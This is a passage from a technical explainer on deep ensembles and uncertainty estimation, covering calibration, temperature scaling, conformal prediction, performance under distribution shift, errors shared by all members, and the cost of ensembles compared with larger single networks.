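The variance counts twice because averaging lowers the actual squared error by the variance, as in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, and raises the error that the pool's own probabilities imply by the same amount. In the example with calibrated members, the actual error falls from 0.160 to 0.131, while the implied error rises from 0.160 to 0.189.

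*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for any number of classes. The pool's probability for its top answer cannot exceed the average probability the members give to their own top answers. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence over a test set equals their average accuracy, so a pool that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident overall.

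### Temperature scaling before or after pooling

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with a single number T:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Practitioners usually choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training).

In the rain example, fitting a temperature to each calibrated network separately gives T = 1, so the pool stays underconfident. Fitting it to the pool gives T = 0.5, which raises 80% to 94% and leaves 50% unchanged. Applying T = 0.5 to both networks before averaging gives the same result. Choosing the temperature by the pool's score matters more than whether it is applied before or after averaging.

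Rahaman and Thiery tested the calibration of pooled predictions on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of such networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
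| One network, recalibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of recalibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, recalibrated after pooling | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

Calibrating the members before pooling more than doubled the pool's calibration error compared with pooling them uncalibrated. This poorly calibrated pool still had a lower NLL than the well-calibrated single network because it was much more accurate.

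Averaging harms calibration most when the members are already underconfident, as networks often are after training with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Thiery measured an ECE of 7.3% for one such network, 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen. The Brier score improved from 0.464 for one network to 0.432 for fifteen. Temperature scaling reduced the four-network pool's ECE to 3.4%. In these experiments with little data, scaling the members before averaging, with a shared temperature chosen for the pool, worked about as well as scaling the pool after averaging.

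Wu and Gales also found little difference between temperature scaling before and after pooling when they chose the temperatures to minimize the ECE on validation data. Across four network designs, the ECE was 1.6% to 3.2% with separate temperatures applied before pooling and 1.6% to 2.2% with a single temperature applied afterwards. One of the four ensembles had an ECE of 1.6% without any scaling. Since an ensemble doesn't always need recalibration, it is worth measuring the pool's calibration first.

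### The 2019 benchmark under shift

A temperature fitted to one set of data may not suit data that differ from it. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 with images, text and online advertisements, comparing ensembles of ten networks with single networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and several approximate Bayesian methods. They fitted the temperatures on ordinary validation data, then tested all the methods on increasingly altered inputs.

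For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. For the advertising task, which was to predict clicks from 39 features, they replaced categories at random to simulate changes in the data. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE over the altered test sets.

| Data | One network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
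|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7%, 28.8% | 4.9%, 18.0% | 3.4%, 17.4% | 3.7%, 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 10.2%, 16.4% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 4.3%, 10.9% | 3.2%, 5.3% |
| Advertisements | 9.7%, 13.5% | 11.3%, 14.9% | 8.5%, 11.6% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

On images, temperature scaling worked well for unaltered and slightly distorted inputs, but its calibration error rose steeply with stronger distortion. The ensembles' error rose much less, probably because averaging lowers confidence most on inputs where the members disagree, while temperature scaling adjusts every prediction by the same rule. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters (pattern detectors) were no better calibrated.

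The advertising results are less favourable. Temperature scaling was worse than no recalibration, and the ensemble's ECE was no lower than a single network's. The ensemble still had the best Brier score at most levels of change, mainly because it did better on the score's calibration component, which conflicts with the ECE result. Dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random. Ensembles therefore held up best across the benchmark as a whole, but not on every measure for every kind of data.

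Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to sort messages into ten internet discussion groups, with 95.5% accuracy. They then added messages from ten other groups, or sentences from an unrelated text collection. None of the ten labels is right for these texts, so a good classifier should give them low confidence. Among predictions above each confidence threshold, those from ensembles were clearly the most accurate. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on messages from the other groups, while temperature scaling hardly raised it. Two methods that were Bayesian only in the last layer made more confident mistakes than an ordinary network.

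The text test shows whether confidence falls when it should, but not whether the probabilities are right. In a similar test on DNA, networks learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were correct.

### Intervals that miss too often

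For numerical predictions, the simplest calibration test is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (Gruich, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the coverage of five-member ensembles on eight sets of molecules, for properties such as solubility and toxicity to the heart. The intervals should have contained 90% of the true values, but they contained between 34% and 66% on seven of the sets and 84% on the eighth.

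If the errors follow a bell curve, an interval with 34% coverage would have to be about 3.8 times as wide to reach 90%. The worst result came from a set with only 272 training molecules, where the ensemble was less accurate than always predicting the average. Even the 84% may be too high, because one of the five repetitions behind it had errors about twice as large as the others, and the researchers suspect that its inflated variance raised the average coverage.

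Because the members were trained on squared error, they had no variance output, and the intervals apparently reflected only their disagreement. The 2017 intervals for song release years had failed in the same way. The molecule results are therefore a warning against leaving out the noise estimate, but they provide little evidence about ensembles that include it. The molecules were difficult for other methods too. A single network that estimated both kinds of uncertainty had coverages of 41% to 81% on the same eight sets.

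### Biosignals from other devices and laboratories

Medical signals change for ordinary reasons, such as a different sensor or a noisy room. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift*, Xia, Han and Mascolo (2022) simulated such changes in heart recordings, breathing sounds, and the voice, cough and breathing recordings used to test for COVID-19. They added static or the sound of television news, flattened loud peaks, deleted segments and dropped samples.

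Of the five methods tested on the COVID-19 task, ensembles did best on accuracy and uncertainty together, but no method stayed well calibrated. In some tests, the average entropy of the predictions fell as their accuracy worsened. Strong static pushed most methods towards "negative", and television noise pushed them towards "positive". A temperature fitted to clean recordings did not keep the calibration error low. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was trustworthy enough under shift.

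More recent results on naturally shifted data are better. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to label each four-second stretch of mouse recordings as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They tested the networks on new mice of the same kind and on five other groups, including mice with narcolepsy, recordings from other laboratories and rats. The ensembles had ten members. The table gives the NLL for two network designs.

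| Design and method | Same kind of mice | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, one network | 0.186 | 0.481 |
| U-Sleep, temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 |
| U-Sleep, ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 |
| CNN-GRU, one network | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| CNN-GRU, temperature scaling | 0.157 | 0.396 |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble | 0.141 | 0.347 |

As in the 2019 benchmark, the ensembles' advantage was larger on the unfamiliar groups, and temperature scaling recovered little of it. Part of the gain came from better accuracy rather than better calibration. Calibration varied a lot between groups, and some averaging methods became underconfident. Four of the five groups had only four to eight recordings each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

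Recalibrating an ensemble, like recalibrating a single network, works less well the more the test data differ from the data used for recalibration. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) reports this pattern for two recalibration methods applied to ensembles, as the molecules in drug-testing data changed over time. On many of the data sets, a plain network was as well calibrated as the ensemble.

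### What calibration cannot test

All these tests compare the total uncertainty with outcomes. An outcome shows how far a prediction was off, but not how much of the error came from noise and how much from ignorance. Xia and colleagues note that uncertainty has no ground truth, and this is especially true of its epistemic part.

In the rain example, sharpening the two calibrated networks' forecasts with T = 0.5 gives the same final forecast every day whether it is done before or after averaging. No calibration test can therefore distinguish the two procedures, but they can split the uncertainty differently. On days when the networks disagree, the pooled forecast is 50% and the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Disagreement accounts for 28% of that total if the split uses the original forecasts of 80% and 20%, and 68% if it uses the sharpened forecasts of 94% and 6%.

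Temperature scaling after pooling can also invalidate the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. On days when the networks agree, the sharpened pool has an entropy of 0.224 nats, but the unsharpened members still average 0.500. Subtracting the members' average from the pool's entropy gives a negative value for disagreement, which is impossible. Applying the shared temperature to each member before pooling can give both a calibrated pool and a valid split, although it doesn't guarantee that the two parts are accurate.

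Splitting the variance wrongly between noise and epistemic uncertainty may not affect calibration on familiar data but can still make the total variance wrong on other data. Suppose a hospital's ensemble is well calibrated for the emergency ward, where nearly all the variance is noise. For the new children's ward, it correctly estimates a noise variance of 100 but estimates an epistemic variance of 50 when the true value is 200. The true total is 300, twice the estimated 150, so a 90% interval covers only about 76% of outcomes. Tests on the emergency ward could not have revealed this problem because epistemic variance contributes so little there.

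Researchers therefore test whether the estimates are useful for particular tasks, or simulate data for which they know the true uncertainty. Sørensen and colleagues tried four tasks with the entropy of the pooled prediction. For the U-Sleep design, replacing one network with an ensemble had these effects:

- When a program rejected the most uncertain stretches of the unfamiliar recordings, the error rate of the rest, averaged over all levels of rejection, fell from 5.4% to 2.7%.
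- The AUROC for recognizing recordings from unfamiliar groups rose from 72% to 81%.
- The AUROC for finding stretches that the human scorers had marked as containing artifacts (disturbances in the signal) rose from 44% to 51%, which is still no better than chance.
- The AUROC for finding stretches that two human scorers had labelled differently hardly changed, from 76% to 77%.

Human disagreement is the usual stand-in for aleatoric uncertainty, so the average entropy of the members should have predicted it better than the total uncertainty did. It did not do so consistently, and the epistemic part was generally a worse predictor. Disagreement between two scorers is a rough measure of ambiguity, since they can make the same choice on an ambiguous stretch or differ because one was careless. But the result shows that the pooled probabilities can improve greatly without the aleatoric or epistemic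 estimate becoming more informative.

### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction corrects the width of intervals without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one, a program divides the size of the error by the ensemble's predicted standard deviation. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest of these ratios, q, and gives every new prediction the interval

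mean ± q × predicted standard deviation

If q is 2.5 instead of the 1.64 for a normal distribution, the original intervals were about a third narrower than they should have been. The ensemble still determines which inputs get wide intervals, and conformal prediction sets the overall scale. New intervals cover at least 90% of outcomes on average, even if the ensemble's variances are inaccurate.

This guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one source. A new hospital or a trend over time breaks exchangeability. If errors on the new data follow a bell curve and are twice as large relative to the predicted standard deviation as in the calibration data, 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes. The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs, so coverage can be too low for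 one group of patients and too high for another. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* found that checking calibration locally exposed problems that overall measures missed.

Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, tested such corrections on five-member ensembles that estimate blood pressure from pulse signals. They fitted the corrections on data from the original source and measured how well they carried over to four outside data sets. They scored each interval by its width plus a penalty if it missed the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval, so an interval from 100 to 140 mmHg scores 160 if the true pressure is 143. Lower scores are better, so making an interval very wide does not improve its score.

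Recalibration helped in these tests even without the guarantee. Ensembles with variance outputs gave the best results when combined with conformal prediction for systolic pressure and temperature scaling of the variances for diastolic pressure. Ensembles trained on squared error needed recalibration before their uncertainty estimates were useful. The calibration set had 16,200 signal segments from only 45 people. Segments from the same person resemble each other, so the set contains much less information about new patients than 16,200 segments from different people would.

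## Errors that all members share

Five networks can agree because they are right or because they all make the same mistake, and their outputs don't show which. If a hospital's records leave out patients who arrive at night, networks trained on those records will all forecast too few admissions, whatever their seeds. A calibration test on the same records won't reveal the problem. A shared design can also cause shared errors. Five networks that are too small to follow a complicated pattern may all simplify it in the same way.

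*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) noted that an ensemble's epistemic estimate leaves out the error from choosing the wrong model. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the overall error comes from that choice.

### Shared errors that look like noise

A network's variance output includes its forecasting errors as well as noise, so an error that all members share can look like noise. If the noise has a variance of 1 and all five networks make the same error of 3 in forecasting the true average, the average squared error is 1 + 3² = 10. Each network then outputs a variance of about 10, and their means agree. All of the ensemble's uncertainty is therefore classified as noise, although nine tenths of it comes from an error that a better model could remove. The total variance is correct, but a user who relied on the split would wrongly conclude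 that improving the model is pointless.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman demonstrate a shared error in *Position*, a 2025 paper that calls epistemic estimates "fundamentally incomplete". They trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with a known function and known noise. For small inputs the function oscillates and the data have almost no noise, while for large inputs the function is simple but the data are noisy. Regularization, which keeps networks from fitting their training data too closely, prevented the ensemble's networks from following the oscillations. As a result, the aleatoric estimate for small inputs was too high and the epistemic estimate was too low.

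They also trained networks on 20 separate data sets, with ten random starts for each, to see how much the predictions could vary. The ensemble's disagreement matched only the part of this variation due to the random starts, as the variance formula by Huang and colleagues implies. Bootstrapped ensembles also underestimated the full variation. For high-stakes uses, they advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking separately for shared errors with held-out data or expert knowledge. Only expert knowledge would help with the missing night admissions, because the held-out records have the same gap.

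### Visible and invisible loss

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the shared part of the error in language models. Even a model that knew the true probability of every next token would have some average NLL, because text is not fully predictable. This is the irreducible loss, E. Anything above it is reducible loss, which they treat as the model's epistemic uncertainty. It has two parts:

average loss of the members − E = (average loss of the members − loss of the pool) + (loss of the pool − E)

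The first bracket is the loss that pooling recovers, called the visible part, and the second is the loss that the pool keeps, called the invisible part. The equation only rearranges terms, but if the pool averages the members' log probabilities, the visible part equals the average KL divergence from the pool to the members, so one can compute it without knowing E or any outcomes.

Suppose the next token is A or B, each with a true probability of 0.5. Three members give A a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.7. Averaging their log probabilities and rescaling gives a pooled probability of 0.84 for A. The members' average loss is 1.035 nats, the pool's loss is 1.003 and the irreducible loss is 0.693. The members' average reducible loss is therefore 0.341 nats. Only 0.031 nats of this, or 9%, is visible as disagreement between members, and the remaining 0.310 is invisible.

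If the true probability of A were 0.84, the pool would be right and the invisible part would be zero. The disagreement would still be 0.031 nats, because the members' predictions have not changed. Disagreement measured this way is a lower bound on the members' average reducible loss, but not an upper bound. It also measures error that pooling has already removed, and it detects none of the error that remains in the pooled prediction, which is the prediction most people use.

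Disagreement can still warn of shared errors if members tend to disagree where those errors are large. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger language model's probabilities in place of the true ones, and tried to predict the members' average reducible loss at individual tokens. For the largest models in four public families, disagreement explained between 27% and 54% of the variation, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of one model. Disagreement explains some of this variation automatically, because the reducible loss includes it. For the researchers' own small byte-level models, entropy predicted the loss better at every size.

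### How both parts shrink as models grow

To see how the two parts change with size, the researchers assembled 72 groups of public language models and trained byte-level models in 35 combinations of size and amount of training data. They tested the models on 96 passages of web text from August 2026, which are less likely than older text to overlap with the public models' training data.

Few of these groups resemble a five-member ensemble. Pythia, a family of models released for research, has up to ten usable seeds per size, but DataDecide and Delphi have three. Each Qwen group pairs a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, so its members differ in training data and procedure as well as in seed. The researchers applied the M/(M − 1) correction to each group's disagreement, which doubles the value for a pair and raises it by half for a group of three. The correction assumes the members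 are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful for the Qwen pairs.

Both parts of the loss fell roughly as a power of the number of weights, N. With an exponent of 0.20, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.20), so a model with ten times as many weights has 63% of the loss. With an exponent of 0.33, it has 47%. The table gives the exponents and the range of model sizes they come from.

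| Family | Members per group | Weights | Visible exponent | Invisible exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level models | 2–3 | 0.9–170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Pythia | 8–10 | 70–405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 3 | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 3 | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 2 | 0.5–15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 |
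| Delphi | 3 | 0.4–9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The exponents depend somewhat on which models are included in the fit. Adding two smaller Pythia sizes lowers that family's visible exponent from 0.20 to 0.14. But in every family the invisible part fell faster than the visible part, so disagreement made up a growing share of the reducible loss even as it shrank.

Delphi has the widest range of large models trained from separate seeds. If the irreducible loss is 0.334 nats per byte, its results are:

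| Delphi model | Reducible loss | Visible | Invisible | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million weights | 0.331 | 0.031 | 0.300 | 9.3% |
| 9.7 billion weights | 0.113 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 14.4% |

Disagreement roughly halved, but the invisible part of the loss fell by two thirds. A real five-member ensemble would recover about 80% of the visible loss, which is 11.5% of the reducible loss for the larger model. The larger Delphi models also trained on far more text than the smaller ones, so size isn't the only reason for the change. But the visible share also rose in the Pythia models, which all trained on the same amount of text, from 8.1% at 14 million weights to 11.7% at 405 million.

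The visible share may remain small even as it grows. Extending the fits to a trillion weights gives visible shares of 13% to 33%, so most of the reducible loss would still be invisible. Varying more than the seed does not necessarily expose much more of it. At a billion weights, the fitted disagreement was 0.029 nats per byte for the Qwen pairs and between 0.021 and 0.025 for DataDecide and Delphi.

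### The unknown irreducible loss

Nobody knows how predictable web text really is, and the visible share depends on the answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss by extending the curve of loss against model size. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model in the study achieved on the test passages, since the irreducible loss cannot be higher than that. Applying different values to the Delphi measurements shows how much the choice matters:

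| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share, 447 million weights | Visible share, 9.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The share grows clearly with the two higher values for the irreducible loss and only slightly with 0.260. It falls with a value of zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict every byte with certainty. The researchers put the turning point for the public families between 0.14 and 0.20 nats per byte. The irreducible loss would have to be far below any loss a model has achieved for the trend to reverse, but the researchers cannot rule this out from their data. The decline in disagreement doesn't depend on the value assumed for the irreducible loss.

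Using a stronger model in place of the truth avoids the assumption, and the visible share again rose overall in all five families tested. However, this check misses any error that the stronger model shares with the members. The risk is greatest for Delphi and Qwen, where the stronger model was a larger one from the same family.

### Training data, context and difficult tokens

In the byte-level models, disagreement between members changed little once training exceeded about 25 bytes of text per weight, which suggests that disagreement does not measure only a lack of data. A small network may be unable to represent everything in its training text, and networks with different seeds may leave out different parts. If so, only larger networks would reduce the disagreement much further.

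Image classifiers behaved differently. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that the uncertainty estimates of five- and ten-member ensembles followed a power law in the number of CIFAR-10 training images. They concluded that typical data sets are too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images for networks with millions of weights, so these classifiers may still be in the early phase that the byte-level models had passed. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on different amounts of data, its uncertainty estimates stayed flat, which they attribute to the huge amount of pretraining text. That experiment drew samples around one solution instead of training separate networks, so it may also have missed disagreement between networks trained from different seeds.

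Beyond a certain length, more context had little effect either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had models predict the same 16,384 tokens from books with more and more of the preceding text. Disagreement fell substantially at first, then levelled off. For three Qwen pairs, each doubling after that lowered it by only 0.001 to 0.002 nats per token, up to a context of 32,768 tokens. For the largest DataDecide model trained on C4, it rose by 0.004 nats per doubling.

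The kind of token mattered more. The researchers sorted tokens into six groups by the entropy a separate language model gave them, and compared the same tokens across Pythia sizes. Disagreement fell quickly with size on tokens that were easy to predict and slowly on hard ones, which may explain why the overall exponent is so small. Hard tokens therefore account for a larger share of the disagreement in larger models. On specialized text such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, disagreement could be several times higher than on web text, but it still fell as the models grew.

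### Collapse in large networks

A common Bayesian argument is that larger networks should disagree more, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested this with ensembles of ten simple networks, varying network width and the number of training images. On handwritten digits, wider networks trained on the same images disagreed less. On CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath expected wide networks trained on few images to disagree most, but instead found a region of low disagreement, the "hole" of the title.

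Inside this region, disagreement could not detect unfamiliar images. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images fell below 50%, so the networks usually disagreed less about the house numbers than about the CIFAR-10 images. Among networks trained on many images, the AUROC also fell below 50% for narrow ones, but detection worked well for wide ones, so size alone doesn't make disagreement useless.

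Fellaji and Pennerath do not determine the cause. Part of it may be that the arithmetic of small ensembles lowers the epistemic share when the members are confident. Training length may also contribute. Every network made the same number of passes over its data, so networks trained on few images also made few updates. These networks may have agreed, like freshly initialized ones, because they had learned little.

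A further hypothesis is that a wide network already averages inside itself: groups of its units would act like separate small networks, and the output would combine their predictions. Suppose small networks have a seed variance of 20 and a shared squared error of 5, so that 80% of their error shows up as disagreement. If each ensemble member is itself the average of ten such networks, the seed variance falls to 2 while the shared error stays at 5, and only 29% of the error shows up as disagreement. The members disagree less because their errors are smaller, but most of the remaining error is shared, so disagreement is a poor measure of it.

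On this account, the visible share should shrink in larger models, whereas Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it grows. Internal averaging removes only errors that differ between the parts of a network, but a larger language model can also learn patterns that a smaller one cannot represent, which reduces the shared error. In the model families that Ravanbakhsh's team measured, the shared error fell faster than the visible error. Fellaji and Pennerath did not measure this share, so the falling disagreement they found on handwritten digits doesn't contradict the language-model results. The hole is more worrying, because the networks there disagreed little despite having seen only a few images.

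How disagreement changes with model size also depends on how the members are produced. In a preliminary experiment with image classifiers of 12 to 60 million weights, Rosso and colleagues found that disagreement rose with size under a variational Bayesian method but not under Monte Carlo dropout. In vision transformers, another type of image classifier, it fell with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such results describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, whether disagreement rises or falls.

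### Graph networks that learn the same function

The design of a network can lead copies trained from different seeds to make similar predictions, even when the network is small. Graph networks process data made of nodes and links, such as molecules or roads. In the usual kind, each layer updates every node using information from its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested five-member ensembles of graph networks on eight data sets in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*

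On classification tasks, the ensembles gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image experiments. On tasks with numerical answers, the gain was typically about 5%. Using ten members changed little, and the gain stayed below 3% on data that differed from the training set.

Most of the small gain did not come from disagreement among the members. When Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average forecast but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member, the NLL was almost the same on two of three numerical tasks. The members' weights did differ, since averaging them into a single network generally gave worse results than using one member. The networks had therefore learned nearly the same function with different weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*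 makes the related point that weights can remain uncertain even when the data fully determine the function.

Vieira and colleagues attribute the members' agreement to smoothing. Because each layer mixes information between neighbours, linked nodes tend to get similar predictions. All members also fit the nodes whose values they saw in training, so each member's deviation from the ensemble average is near zero there. The deviation can change only slowly from one node to the next, so it can become large only at nodes that are poorly connected to the training nodes.

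They turned this into a bound. The roughness of a set of predictions is the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two ends. If the members fit the training nodes exactly, then

total variance between members ≤ (average roughness − smallest possible roughness) / λ

where λ is larger when the remaining nodes are better connected to the training nodes. Take a road with three sensors in a row, where the outer two have known values of 0 and 10. A prediction of 5 for the middle one gives the smallest possible roughness, 5² + 5² = 50, and λ is 2. If the networks' average roughness is 52, their variance at the middle sensor can be at most 1. The true value there might be 1 or 9, and the bound would be the same. The assumption of smoothness limits the disagreement whether or not it is correct.

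The theorem applies only to predictions about nodes, and it doesn't establish how smooth trained networks will be. It is consistent with the ensemble's largest gain, about 14%, which came on a data set where linked nodes often have different values, but that gain was very uncertain.

The clearest failure was on a real road network, where the task was to estimate traffic speeds at places without measurements.

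| Method | NLL | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Same bell curve everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant bell curve but had a much worse NLL because it was overconfident. The Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes speeds vary smoothly along the roads, correctly became less certain away from the measurements. The Bayesian graph network also did better than the ensemble, so graph networks can give more useful uncertainty estimates than separate seeds did here. The comparison is imperfect because the Bayesian graph network was smaller.

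Vieira and colleagues call the lack of disagreement "epistemic collapse", but they mostly measure it against the aleatoric estimate. By that standard, the language models would seem to have collapsed too. The disagreement of the largest Delphi models is only 3.6% of their total loss, although it is perhaps 9% to 14% of the loss that a better model could remove. For the road network, the Gaussian process shows that at least 1.53 of the single network's 2.51 nats were avoidable. Pooling recovered 0.12 nats, or at most about 8% of the avoidable loss. This share is approximate because the single network's score varied a lot between runs. Much of the remaining loss came from variances that were too small, which recalibration could partly correct. The language models were already well calibrated, so recalibrating them would recover very little of the avoidable loss that their disagreement doesn't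 reveal.

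## What an ensemble costs and what can replace it

Five networks recover only part of the avoidable error and need about five times as much compute as one. A single larger network could use the same compute instead. Another option is to approximate the ensemble with less compute, which loses some of the disagreement between networks.

### The cost of five networks

Five networks take five times as much compute to train and five times as much space to store as one, and every prediction takes five runs. The search for good training settings only needs to be done once, because all five networks can use the same settings.

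Parallel hardware saves time but doesn't reduce the other resources an ensemble needs. Each of the speech recognizers that Malinin and Gales trained took eight days on eight GPUs. Training five would take 320 GPU-days, which is still eight days on 40 GPUs. The five models can also run at the same time on separate machines, so a prediction takes as long as the slowest one. An ensemble that averages probabilities at every token has to wait for the slowest model at every token.

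When the networks in an ensemble run one after another on a single device, their running times add up. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an image classifier with 87 million weights took 5.2 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, so five in a row would take 26. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) reports that, on a small processor for embedded devices, a network that reads handwritten digits took 8.2 milliseconds for a batch of 128 images, and ten networks took 81.7. One network had taken 59 milliseconds before the program was adapted to the processor. Five adapted networks, at about 41 milliseconds, would therefore be faster than one unadapted network.

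With language models, memory often runs out first. A model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so five take up 70. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, observe that keeping five large language models in memory is impossible in many settings.

### One larger network for the same budget

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the amount of training text. The compute used to train five models could therefore train one model with five times the weights on the same text, and that model would take as much compute to run as the ensemble. If more text is available, the same training compute could instead train a model with √5, or about 2.2, times the weights on 2.2 times the text. This model would take less than half as much compute to run as the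 five. In either case, the ensemble is better only if pooling the five models' predictions lowers the loss by more than the extra size or text does.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger image classifier can match an ensemble in accuracy, uncertainty and robustness. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ensemble of four standard networks with one wider network, matched for performance rather than compute. The two had nearly the same Brier score and improved on a single standard network for largely the same images. Disagreement between ensemble members therefore indicated where a larger network would do better, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should. But anyone able to use the larger network could get that improvement directly.

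In tests of five-member image ensembles, the members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but they were also less certain individually. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost equal for the two groups. On this evidence, disagreement adds little to what a single network's confidence already shows. However, the unfamiliar images belonged to the same classes as the training images, and the finding doesn't hold for every kind of unfamiliar input. When English–German translation networks copied French text, they were more confident than usual but disagreed more.

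The case for ensembles is stronger when training data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, increasing model size eventually made the loss worse because the larger models memorized the text. Raising the penalty on large weights to as much as 30 times its usual strength prevented this, and the loss then fell steadily with size. The fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 nats per token, the estimated lowest loss for a single model of any size.

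An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each already beats that limit. With M such models, the loss was roughly 3.34 + 0.23/M, so it fell from 3.57 for one model towards 3.34 as more were added. By this rule, five would reach about 3.39. The fitted curve gives about 3.47 for a single model with 1.4 billion weights, nearly as many as the five have together. The five would use about twice as much training compute, because the smaller models are trained for 16 passes over the text and the larger one for 8. But Kim and colleagues had tuned the number of passes for each size, so more passes would probably not have helped the larger model.

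The members must be large enough, however, because even an unlimited ensemble of models with 150 million weights would not reach the single-model limit of 3.43. The best settings also differed between a single model and an ensemble. Doubling the number of readings and halving the penalty on large weights made each member memorize more but lowered the limit for the ensemble of 300-million-weight models from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that members trained this way pick up different features of the text.

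The best ensemble had five models with 1.4 billion weights each. The standard method would have needed an estimated 3.75 times as much text to reach the same loss as this ensemble, and 2.09 times as much to match one such model trained with the stronger penalty.

They also continued training an existing model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of four copies averaged 40.4% on three mathematics tests, compared with 35.8% for one copy. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%, but it used settings from earlier work that had done poorly on the 4 billion tokens.

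In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked with only 100 million tokens. They fitted rules for choosing the training settings and for dividing compute between using larger models and using more models. Their method lowered the loss by more than 0.15 nats compared with earlier methods, and ensembling allowed the loss to keep falling as compute increased. The training settings changed too, so the 0.15 nats do not measure the benefit of ensembling alone.

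The extent of this advantage depends on how wide the larger model can be. In the theoretical model of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), when width is limited, widening one network works better at small budgets and ensembling works better at larger ones. If the limit is sixteen times as high and ensembles have at most 32 members, the widest single network beats ensembles of narrower networks at large budgets.

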